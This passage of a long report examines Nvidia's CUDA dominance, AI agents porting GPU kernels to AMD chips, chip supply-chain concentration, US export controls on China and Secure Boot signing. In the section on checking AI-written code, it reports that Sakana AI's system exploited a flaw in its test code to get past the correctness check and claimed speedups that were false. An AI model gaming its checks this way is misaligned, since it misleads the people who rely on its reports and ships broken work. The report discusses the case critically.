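| Driver | Reserves memory, moves data and starts kernels | The list of requests and results | Reliability across thousands of chips |
| Libraries | Supply finished kernels for common calculations | The name of each function and what it computes | Speed |
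| Tools | Find errors and show where a program spends its time | Tools that do the same job | Detailed knowledge of how the chip behaves |

The CUDA compiler first produces PTX, an intermediate form that Nvidia documents and keeps fairly stable. It then translates the PTX into machine code specific to one generation of chips, and Nvidia mostly does not document that code. Anyone who wants to run compiled CUDA programs on another company's chip usually starts from the PTX.

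### One matrix multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free framework that originated at Meta, and rarely touch CUDA directly. Suppose a researcher multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

1. The researcher types `A @ B`. PyTorch checks where the matrices are stored and in what number format, and selects its routine for Nvidia chips.
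2. The routine calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, and passes it the sizes and memory addresses.
3. cuBLAS picks one of its many finished kernels to suit the sizes, the number format and the model of chip.
4. The driver puts the kernel in a queue for the chip, and PyTorch carries on without waiting for the answer.
5. The chip divides the result into square tiles and works on many of them at once. For each tile it copies pieces of A and B into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits, multiplies them, and writes the finished tile to main memory.

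PyTorch's code is public and Nvidia documents the cuBLAS functions, so a rival can see exactly what to supply at step 2. The know-how is in steps 3 and 5.

The result has about 16.8 million entries, and each takes 4,096 multiplications, for a total of 69 billion. A naive kernel that fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication would make 137 billion reads. If the kernel instead computes the result in 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 entries, each tile needs 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B, or about a million numbers. The total falls to 1.07 billion reads, 128 times fewer.

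Bigger tiles save more reads until they no longer fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices, which is why cuBLAS contains so many kernels. A student could write a naive kernel that gives correct answers in an afternoon, but it would be too slow to make a chip worth buying. Phoenix's programmer had an easier job because a printer routine only has to run as fast as the printer.

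### Translating the source code

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, copied CUDA's interface and changed the names. A CUDA program reserves memory with the command `cudaMalloc`. In HIP, AMD's version of the language, the command is `hipMalloc`, and a conversion tool can make thousands of such replacements automatically. PyTorch's developers use this method to produce its AMD version from its CUDA code. On an AMD chip, PyTorch still calls the device "cuda" so that existing scripts run without changes.

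AMD's legal position is at least as good as Google's was when it copied lines of Java, and Nvidia does not appear to have challenged HIP in court. The difficulties are technical. For example, Nvidia's chips run copies of a kernel in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64. A kernel that assumes 32 may give wrong answers on AMD's chip or leave half of each group idle. Some programmers also write the most demanding parts of a kernel directly in PTX, which the translation tool does not convert. Translation therefore works worst on the kernels most carefully tuned for Nvidia, which tend to matter most for speed.

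### Running CUDA programs on other chips

ZLUDA, a project by the programmer Andrzej Janik, is meant to run CUDA programs on AMD chips so that developers don't have to convert them. It substitutes for Nvidia's driver and translates a compiled program's PTX into AMD instructions as the program runs. When the program calls a function from cuBLAS, ZLUDA passes the call to AMD's equivalent library. AMD funded the work for about two years, then stopped. Janik published the code in early 2024 and withdrew it that August, after AMD's lawyers disputed that he had permission to release it. He then began rebuilding ZLUDA from an older version.

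SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, compiles the developer's original CUDA source code for AMD chips. It also accepts passages written in PTX.

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA development kit has a clause aimed at projects like these. It forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for another company's hardware. The clause had been in Nvidia's online terms since 2021, but it attracted wide attention only in March 2024, when a developer noticed it in the licence text that comes with the software.

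The clause's wording covers ZLUDA much better than HIP or SCALE, because ZLUDA works on the output of Nvidia's tools, while HIP and SCALE work on the developer's own source code. Someone who compiles that code with SCALE need not use Nvidia's tools at all. But the clause is a contract term, normally accepted by the developer who compiled the program, and that developer may have no connection to the customer who later runs it on an AMD chip. Such a term is also harder to enforce in the EU than in the United States.

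The clause probably deters large companies most. They have the most to lose in a lawsuit and could have done the most to make ZLUDA reliable. But the clause cannot stop a company from writing new kernels for its own chips.

### Working above CUDA

The line `A @ B` contains nothing specific to CUDA, so a chipmaker can leave it unchanged and replace the software and hardware beneath it. Google does this for its TPUs (tensor processing units), the accelerators it designs for itself. The XLA compiler turns the calculations in a PyTorch program into TPU code without using CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so a company that can afford Google's investment in chips and software can build a leading model without CUDA.

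This route works well for standard calculations and less well for new ones. FlashAttention, a much faster way to do one of the main calculations in language models, first appeared in 2022 as a set of CUDA kernels for Nvidia chips. Users of other chips had to wait for someone to write an equivalent. Nvidia benefits from each such invention as long as most inventors work on its hardware.

Some newer languages are meant to let programmers write a kernel once for several kinds of chip. In OpenAI's Triton, the programmer describes what to do with each tile, and the compiler decides how to divide the work and use the fast memory. Kirkwood notes that Triton long worked only on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia keeps it compatible with each new design, so it is more a part of Nvidia's ecosystem than a challenge to it. That is less true now. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an AI agent that tunes Triton kernels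 for AMD's chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses a similar language, TileLang, and its founder has credited TileLang and coding agents with making AI software easier to develop, as 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026) recounts.

OpenCL is a reason for caution because it has offered a common language for graphics chips from any maker since 2009 but has never displaced CUDA. An OpenCL kernel could run on many chips but usually ran well only on the one its author had tuned it for.

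Changes in demand may favour the newer languages. AI companies now do much of their computing for inference, or running finished models rather than training them. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a South Korean company that sells rival inference chips, told Business Insider that CUDA is no longer a factor in inference because buyers care more about cost than peak performance and prefer software that works on several chips. Nvidia replies that inference and AI agents increase the need to tune hardware and software together.

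### Having AI write the kernels

With all of these routes, someone still has to tune kernels for the new chip, and few people are good at it. In 2026, companies began giving much of this work to AI.

Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, said his team used coding agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in about 10 hours. "CUDA-like" means that the software does for d-Matrix's chip what CUDA does for Nvidia's, not that existing CUDA programs will run on it. The Next Web reported how long the work took but not how fast the resulting kernels run, and the tiling example shows how much that speed can matter.

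Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one model working on AMD's MI355X accelerator in about three days, and that such work previously took up to 12 months. Claude wrote almost all of the kernels by itself.

Prompt processing, the part of inference in which a model reads the user's whole request, consists largely of big matrix multiplications. The model then writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. This step depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory and needs different tuning. Anthropic's three days therefore covered one of the two main parts of inference, for one model, and no training.

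The 12 months is also the top of a range. Modular, a company that makes AI software for several brands of chip, tuned its product for the same AMD accelerator in 14 days, a year before Anthropic's announcement (Modular, 2025). Three days is about 120 times faster than 12 months but less than 5 times faster than 14 days. Modular had a head start because its software ran on the new chip as soon as engineers installed it. The time AI saves therefore depends a great deal on the software a company already has, and is probably greatest for companies that have relied entirely on CUDA.

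SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat* reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. In its announcement of the deal, AMD says Anthropic will install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newer accelerators and that the two companies will use Claude to speed up AMD's software development. Anthropic has reasons to advertise the result, since it sells Claude and benefits from having more than one chip supplier. But it would be unlikely to order so many chips if it doubted that its models would run well on them.

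SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks AMD has an advantage with AI agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that finds a kernel running slowly can read the compiler's code to find out why. Nvidia keeps much of the equivalent code secret, which made CUDA harder for people to copy but may also make it harder for outsiders' agents to improve. Nvidia's own agents can read it, and Ankit Patel, who runs Nvidia's developer programme, said the company uses them to speed up CUDA's development and test it on a larger scale.

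### Checking what the AI wrote

Chris Lattner, who runs Modular, calls the excitement "very overblown". He told Business Insider that writing code is a small part of building software and that tuning it for production is the hard part. He also points out that AI models have few public examples of chip software to learn from. Bing Xu, who sold an earlier chip-software start-up to Nvidia, thinks checking code is now the bottleneck, because agents can write it much faster than anyone can verify it.

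Lattner and Xu had both made their arguments by August 2026, before Anthropic announced its result in November. Claude wrote nearly all the kernels despite the lack of examples, which weakens Lattner's point, but Xu's objection is harder to answer.

Checking a kernel is difficult. Computers round off numbers, so adding a long list in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a tiled kernel changes the order. A tester therefore cannot require an exact match with Nvidia's kernel and has to decide how much error to allow. A faulty kernel may stay within that limit on the test data. It may also work whenever a matrix divides evenly into tiles of 128 but fail on one with 4,100 columns. In 1984 a reviewer could start *Flight Simulator* on a clone and see whether it ran, but a small error in a training kernel might spoil the model for weeks before anyone noticed.

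Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into this problem in February 2025, when it announced that its AI system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside programmers found that some were slower and did not work properly, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test code to bypass the check for correct answers. The same month, Stanford researchers released KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The best models of the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of them. Today's models are far better, but a kernel can still pass the test without doing the job.

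Companies copying CUDA have the advantage that they can run the original kernel on an Nvidia chip as often as they like and compare its answers with those of their own version, so an agent can always check its work. AMD's GEAK agent also searches a project for existing tests before changing a kernel. These checks work better for established calculations than for new ones, which may not have a trusted version yet.

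InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measures how fast chips serve complete models, regardless of who or what wrote the kernels. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) tracked one Alibaba model on AMD's MI355X from February to May. Software updates over those three months increased output per chip by up to 19 times on the same chip. Part of the change was in how the software spread the model over the chips, with eight chips for each copy in the first test and two or four in the later ones.

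The February software worked, but in the worst case a customer would have needed 19 times as many chips to get the output the hardware could deliver. A port finished in three days might therefore still be far too slow to use. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026) lists what engineers had to tune for another model, including the matrix multiplications, communication between chips, and the scheduling that decides when to read new prompts and when to continue answers already under way.

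Nvidia no longer always wins on the same benchmark. AMD (2026) reports that it took the lead within days of the Chinese company MiniMax releasing its M3 model, and that Nvidia quickly caught up. AMD prefers to write about contests in which it did well, but if the two companies are trading the lead within weeks on a new model, CUDA's twenty-year head start matters less for popular models than it used to. It probably still matters a lot for the thousands of less popular programs that no rival has tuned.

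### Huang's case for open models

In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued before Congress for policies that would help keep CUDA in use, though his Senate statement does not name it. He told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first, and that open models are important to the country's freedom to innovate (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In a private House session two days earlier, he said that Americans should be able to use open and closed models that had passed rigorous evaluation and met safety and security requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026).

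Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, connects support for open models with keeping CUDA relevant. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026), Nvidia likes these models because the businesses and regional cloud companies that run them have no chips of their own to fall back on, unlike Google and Amazon. Huang put open models' share of tokens (the pieces of text that models produce) at one in four early in 2026.

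The chips used to develop an open model could also matter, because the model's first well-tuned kernels will probably be for those chips. Wccftech's *Huawei can see massive demand globally if NVIDIA continues to see pressure* reports that at an earlier closed-door meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang raised the possibility of an open Chinese model trained on Huawei's chips. He feared that such a model would create global demand for Huawei's hardware.

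Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since it favours selling more Nvidia chips abroad, but it fits Farrell and Newman's expectation that cutting customers off encourages them to build alternatives. It also complicates governing through CUDA, because foreign customers will stay with American technology more readily if they believe Washington will not use it against them. The policy therefore works best if the US seldom uses the power it preserves. AI-written kernels also weaken the argument. If an agent can move an open model to a different chip in days, it matters less whether developers built it on Nvidia's hardware or Huawei's.

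### What rules CUDA could carry

Nvidia has already used a software licence to restrict the use of its hardware at least once. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce gaming cards' driver to forbid using the cards in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The gaming cards were much cheaper than Nvidia's data-centre products and good enough for many AI tasks. Owners needed the driver to use the cards, so they had to accept the licence. Nvidia could also expect to notice large violations, because a company renting out gaming cards has to advertise them.

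The rule protected Nvidia's prices, but a government might want to go further and have CUDA report any customer who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing. Nvidia could add a counter to the driver, but customers could keep using older versions, since Nvidia cannot recall software they have already downloaded. New chips need a recent driver, so the counter would spread only as fast as customers replaced their hardware. Customers could also remove the counter from the driver unless the chip itself blocked altered software.

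The customers such a rule most needed to reach would also be best able to avoid it. Google already trains its leading models without CUDA, and Amazon has its own accelerators. Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's and can now move work to AMD's. Smaller companies would find it harder to leave CUDA, but they rarely train models large enough for a government to worry about. The biggest clone makers could likewise have avoided IBM's conditions most cheaply.

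A mild rule could last longer. Nvidia's customers have written millions of lines of code around CUDA, and few would move all of it to avoid a requirement as small as filling in a form. Nvidia might also delay a substitute that works for everyone by buying the companies that could supply one. It bought Xu's earlier start-up, and 凤凰网科技 describes Modular as now belonging to Qualcomm, a chipmaker with its own products to promote. But an open-source substitute is hard to remove from the market by buying it, and much of AMD's software, along with Triton and TileLang, is already open source.

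A company with a perfect substitute for CUDA would still need chips to run it on. In 1984 a manufacturer that licensed the Phoenix BIOS could buy the same Intel processor that IBM used. Today AMD and Google design accelerators that can replace Nvidia's, but both depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips.

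## Chip manufacturing: a chokepoint that the right to copy does not open

Besides TSMC's factories, making an accelerator takes machines, memory and software that only a few other companies supply. A PC clone maker had to replace only the BIOS, but a country that loses access to advanced chips may have to replace half a dozen steps, and failing at any one of them can leave it without a competitive accelerator.

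### From a design to a finished accelerator

Engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software because a chip like Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to place or check by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of this software.

The finished layout goes to a factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, which builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about a fourteenth of the wavelength used by the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for sale. They cost around $250 million each, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival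 Western chip power* (2025).

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks with extremely fine wiring. TSMC does most of that too.

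### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. In high-bandwidth memory, the leading firm has about 57 percent and the other two split the rest almost evenly:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

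In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu applies the index to the whole AI supply chain. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would result in that score, which is easier to picture.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
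| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | Top firm, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The packaging score includes only TSMC's share (90² = 8,100), but the other 10 percent could add at most 100 points. The figure for AI models is rougher because it comes from a single service that routes requests to different companies' models.

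US antitrust agencies treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing and AI models score below that, although debates about competition focus mostly on them. Akimitsu points out that antitrust agencies can do little about the steps with the highest scores, since reviewing mergers cannot create a competitor to ASML.

The index measures how concentrated a market is now, but not how long a competitor would need to enter it. In 1981 IBM was the only source of its BIOS, so that market would also have scored 10,000, but Phoenix was selling a substitute 33 months after the PC's launch. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019.

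### Why a description of the machine is not enough

ASML's patents and basic method are public. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius that gives off EUV light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine has to direct it with mirrors in a vacuum.

Even an excellent mirror absorbs about 30 percent of extreme ultraviolet light. If the light bounces off eleven mirrors, about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead of 70, only 0.9 percent would reach it, and the machine would need more than twice as long to expose each wafer. Anyone can do this calculation, but Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, takes months to make one mirror.

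The mirrors are among the hardest parts to match, but a rival has to match many others too. An ASML machine has 100,000 components from 5,000 vendors, according to *Chinese Chip Executives Propose 2026-30 Plan to Build Domestic ASML-Style EUV System*. Chinese institutes have made progress on the lasers, the optics and the stages that move the wafer, but have struggled to combine them into a complete machine.

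Much of the knowledge is also in the heads of ASML's engineers. Phoenix chose a programmer who had never seen IBM's code, whereas the Chinese government recruited people because they had worked on ASML's machines. Reuters found that former ASML engineers, some of them working under false names, had built an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. About 100 recent graduates took apart lithography components and put them back together while cameras filmed each desk. People familiar with the project said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

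The prototype was producing EUV light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip by that December, largely because the team could not get optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

ASML's legal rights have done little to protect it in China. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support. The Shenzhen team had little to fear from an American or Dutch court, and it had inside knowledge and salvaged ASML parts, but it still could not make a chip. Legal freedom to copy would therefore not have been enough.

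### A public standard and a 20 percent yield

High-bandwidth memory has a published interface. The industry body JEDEC issues the standard for HBM3E, the version China is now trying to make. The standard specifies 1,024 data lines per stack. At 9.6 gigabits a second per line, a stack transfers about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Notebookcheck.

CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary computer memory, can follow that standard as easily as SK Hynix can. Its difficulty is yield, the share of its products that work. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, puts the yield at 20 to 30 percent. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives yields of about 30 percent for making the memory chips and 70 percent for stacking and finishing them, which multiply to about 21 percent.

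At the reported yields, an accelerator with eight memory stacks would use up the material for about 38 stacks. Even perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 30 percent. Tom's Hardware and others had forecast that stacking, bonding and warped chips would limit Chinese output. If the reported yields are right, CXMT is losing more in making the chips than in these later steps.

### How American rules reach foreign products

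ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix are not American companies, but US export controls cover many of their products.

Some products come under the rules because they contain controlled American content. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25 percent of the product's value, so a $60 million machine with $9 million of such content (15 percent) would be exempt. For certain lithography machines, Washington has lowered the threshold to zero unless the exporting country has an equivalent control. PhoneArena's *SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine* gives American-made parts as the reason China cannot buy some DUV machines.

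The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers products with no American content if a company makes them using specified American technology, software or equipment. If a Taiwanese factory uses an American etching machine to make a chip designed in Shenzhen, the chip may need a US licence. Washington used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC had a strong reason to obey because its factories need American machines, spare parts and software. The United States extended the rule to advanced AI chips in 2022, and in December 2024 it added explicit controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Notebookcheck notes.

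With ASML, Washington has relied more on persuading the Dutch government, which it began pressing in 2018 to block EUV sales to China. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there. The Dutch also restrict some immersion DUV machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would test that cooperation. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) says the bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to match the American rules. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) says that if they refused, the United States could extend its controls to their equipment. In early December the Dutch parliament warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to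 protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) adds that Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support against it.

The ban on support can affect lithography machines sold years earlier, because they need spare parts and skilled maintenance. IBM had no comparable power, since a BIOS chip kept working for as long as the computer did without IBM's support. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Chinese factories have been preparing to lose support by using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

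### What China can make in late 2026

| Step | China | Foreign leader |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 | ASML supplies about 130 a year |
| EUV light sources | 15 watts and about 100 watts from two prototypes | About 600 watts in ASML's production machines |
| Complete EUV machines | A prototype that had exposed no wafers by August 2026 | Commercial chips since 2019 |
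| High-bandwidth memory | HBM3E at a yield of 20 to 30 percent | Korean firms preparing for HBM4E |

Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, makes the immersion DUV machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that a handful of machines is little evidence of readiness for mass production, which depends on yield, speed, reliability and how accurately each layer lines up with the one below. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier machine, from a team that Aishengna later absorbed, with an ASML model from 2008.

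These machines also depend on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and delays among domestic suppliers have limited this year's output. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the leading Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from used ASML machines, as some parts of the EUV prototype did. If so, China cannot build many more machines this way.

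The 15-watt EUV source belongs to the start-up Langdao Silex, which says that 90 percent of the source's components are Chinese (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). If a machine with a 600-watt source exposes 200 wafers an hour and only light limits its speed, it would expose five an hour with a 15-watt source. Langdao Silex expects to have a commercial product within three to five years, but experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Their view doesn't necessarily contradict the 2030 estimate for the Shenzhen prototype, since a machine can produce a few working chips long before a factory can make money with it.

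China can already make fairly advanced chips without EUV. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, exposes the same layer several times on ASML's DUV machines to get finer patterns than one exposure can print. Each extra exposure takes time and risks misaligning the pattern. Every advanced chip China makes still comes from factories equipped with ASML machines.

Memory is a second problem for Chinese accelerators. According to Wccftech, their makers have relied for several years on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that they stockpiled before the US controls. CXMT has since sent samples of the older HBM3 to Huawei. Reuters reported in August that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027. Until CXMT's output grows, a factory that makes more processors may not have enough memory to go with them.

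### Six weeks without design software

In 2025 the United States also briefly restricted sales of chip design software to China. In late May the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed a licence for these sales. Synopsys halted sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecast. The department dropped the requirement on 2 July, and the companies began restoring access.

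The episode was a brief natural experiment. Six weeks was far too short for a Chinese company to write a replacement, or for most customers to abandon software they already had. The restrictions seem to have mainly hurt new projects. Synopsys later told investors that they had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China.

The cut-off gave Chinese chip designers a reason to look for domestic software, but no good substitute had appeared by March 2026. That month the head of Empyrean, a Chinese supplier of design software, joined other industry leaders in calling the country's chip-tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They had a motive to say so because they wanted government help, but companies with a competitive product seldom describe their own industry that way.

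Washington lifted the cut-off as part of a trade truce, not because China had found a substitute. Under the truce, China agreed to approve more exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products. China processes about 90 percent of the world's supply, which gives rare-earth processing an index score of 8,100, the same as TSMC's packaging. This gave China a chokepoint of its own to bargain with when it could not copy the American one in time.

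China's hold on gallium, a metal used in some chips, is even stronger. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. Akimitsu shows why price is a poor measure of this kind of threat. A small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If gallium made up 0.01 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold price increase would make the chip only 0.09 percent more expensive. A manufacturer could easily pay that, but it could not make the chip without gallium.

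Gallium should be easier to replace than an EUV machine. Refineries outside China process about a third of the world's alumina, the material aluminium is made from, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could add the equipment to recover it without opening a new mine. Rare-earth processing would take much longer to rebuild, so China's bargaining power over rare earths may last for years.

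### Whether the controls delay China or speed it up

ASML has called the MATCH Act a bad idea and argues that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking. Chinese factories' equipment purchases give this some support. Domestic suppliers' share of those purchases rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025, a period that began with the sweeping American controls of 2022. Factories adding capacity must now buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers.

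The controls also changed what Chinese factories were willing to buy. When factories could order from ASML, they had little reason to risk production on untested Chinese machines. Huawei now invests in toolmakers and persuades factories to try their products. A Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc compared this to project management and said that a prototype achieves nothing by itself. The Chinese government also requires factories to buy from Chinese toolmakers, whereas early clone makers had to win over sceptical customers one at a time.

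The evidence for delay is also good. Three people told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's output of advanced chips, even though they had every reason to play up the success of the project they were describing. The equipment figures, broken down by type, also support this. In 2025 Chinese suppliers accounted for more than 40 percent of purchases of etching and thin-film deposition equipment, but only 18 percent of lithography purchases, and those were mostly machines for older chips and for packaging.

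Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different equipment. The controls have delayed China the most where it was furthest behind. Where Chinese companies already had usable products, foreign restrictions brought them customers, which helped them improve. In EUV they had nothing to sell, so the extra demand could only pay for research.

It is much harder to say how fast China would have moved without any controls. Its government wanted a domestic chip industry before 2018 and was already spending heavily on one. Neither the 35 percent share nor the EUV prototype can therefore be credited entirely to American policy.

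ASML and the Chinese developers also have similar reasons to exaggerate China's progress. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's system sales, and the company wants to keep those sales. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist interviewed by Jo, suspects that Chinese announcements are partly meant to convince Washington that the restrictions are pointless. He recalls the excitement over an earlier Chinese lithography machine and has yet to hear of any factory using it in mass production.

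Advance warning also weakens the controls, and this is less disputed. Factories that expect a ban have a reason to buy equipment early. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, when it accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales, about twice its present share, though some of this was ordinary expansion. A later ban on sales does not affect the machines that factories already have, which helps explain why the MATCH Act's sponsors want to restrict maintenance too.

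### What governments lose if production spreads

Concentrated chipmaking also lets governments track how many advanced chips exist and where they go. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what governments would need if they later decided to restrain AI development. Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing. Under it, countries would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track each new chip from the factory.

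Tracking new chips is practical while a few factories make nearly all high-end chips. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, because inspectors can start at the factory instead of searching for hidden equipment. If manufacturing spread to many places, the change would be difficult to reverse. Developers could also link small groups of untracked chips into a large training run, and better algorithms would let each group do more.

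Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, governments should allow its export only to countries likely to accept inspections later. This advice is hard to follow with China, because the agreement Barnett has in mind would depend on Chinese cooperation, and refusing China the machines gives it a reason to build a supply chain that no other government can inspect without China's permission.

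If China built a separate supply chain, it might still be possible to count the chips it made. A few large factories with close ties to the state would be easy to find, and inspectors could monitor them if Beijing agreed. But the United States could no longer act without that agreement. It can now restrict a Chinese company's chips by giving orders to TSMC or pressuring the Netherlands, and neither would work on a factory that used only Chinese machines.

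Withholding chips also does less to stop people from using a model than from training one. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. China could therefore run powerful models even if it had too few chips to train their successors as fast as American companies do.

The loss of control would be greater if China began exporting advanced chips or the machines that make them. Other countries could then turn to China when they disliked Washington's conditions, much as PC makers could turn to Phoenix when they disliked IBM's. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on any rule for those buyers, or each could win customers by asking less of them. China is now short of advanced memory for its own accelerators, so it has little to offer other countries.

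## Signed firmware: from Secure Boot to controls inside AI chips

By the late 1980s PC makers could choose among several suppliers of BIOS code, and they can get the equivalent even more easily today. The BIOS is firmware, the software stored in a device to start and control its hardware. In the late 1990s a BIOS still started up in a mode meant for the original PC's processor, with access to only one megabyte of memory, so Intel began designing a successor for its Itanium server processors. An industry group took over the specification in 2005 and publishes it as UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface). Anyone may write UEFI firmware, and much of Intel's own code for it is open source.

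No company could now control PCs by withholding the firmware. But since 2012 most new PCs have come with Secure Boot, which lets an operating system start only if its first program carries a signature that traces back to Microsoft. The owner can change a setting to lift this restriction. Secure Boot is meant to block malicious programs that load before the operating system and can then hide from it.

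### How a PC checks a signature

A signing key is a secret number used to mark software as approved. It has a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm a mark but not to make one. Secure Boot uses the public key to check the boot program, the first part of Windows to run.

1. Microsoft puts the program through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any size to a short number, its digest. Changing one character of the program gives a completely different digest.
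2. Microsoft combines the digest with its secret key. The result is the signature, which Microsoft attaches to the program.
3. The PC maker stores Microsoft's public key in the firmware before selling the PC.
4. When the owner switches the PC on, the firmware calculates the digest of the program on the disk.
5. The firmware uses the public key to recover the original digest from the signature. If the two digests match and the program is not on a list of revoked ones, the firmware runs it.

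Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the digest is 2, the secret key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. Microsoft raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. The firmware raises 29 to the third power, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. This matches the digest, so the program passes. If someone alters the program and its digest becomes 5, the old signature still yields 2, so the PC refuses to run the program.

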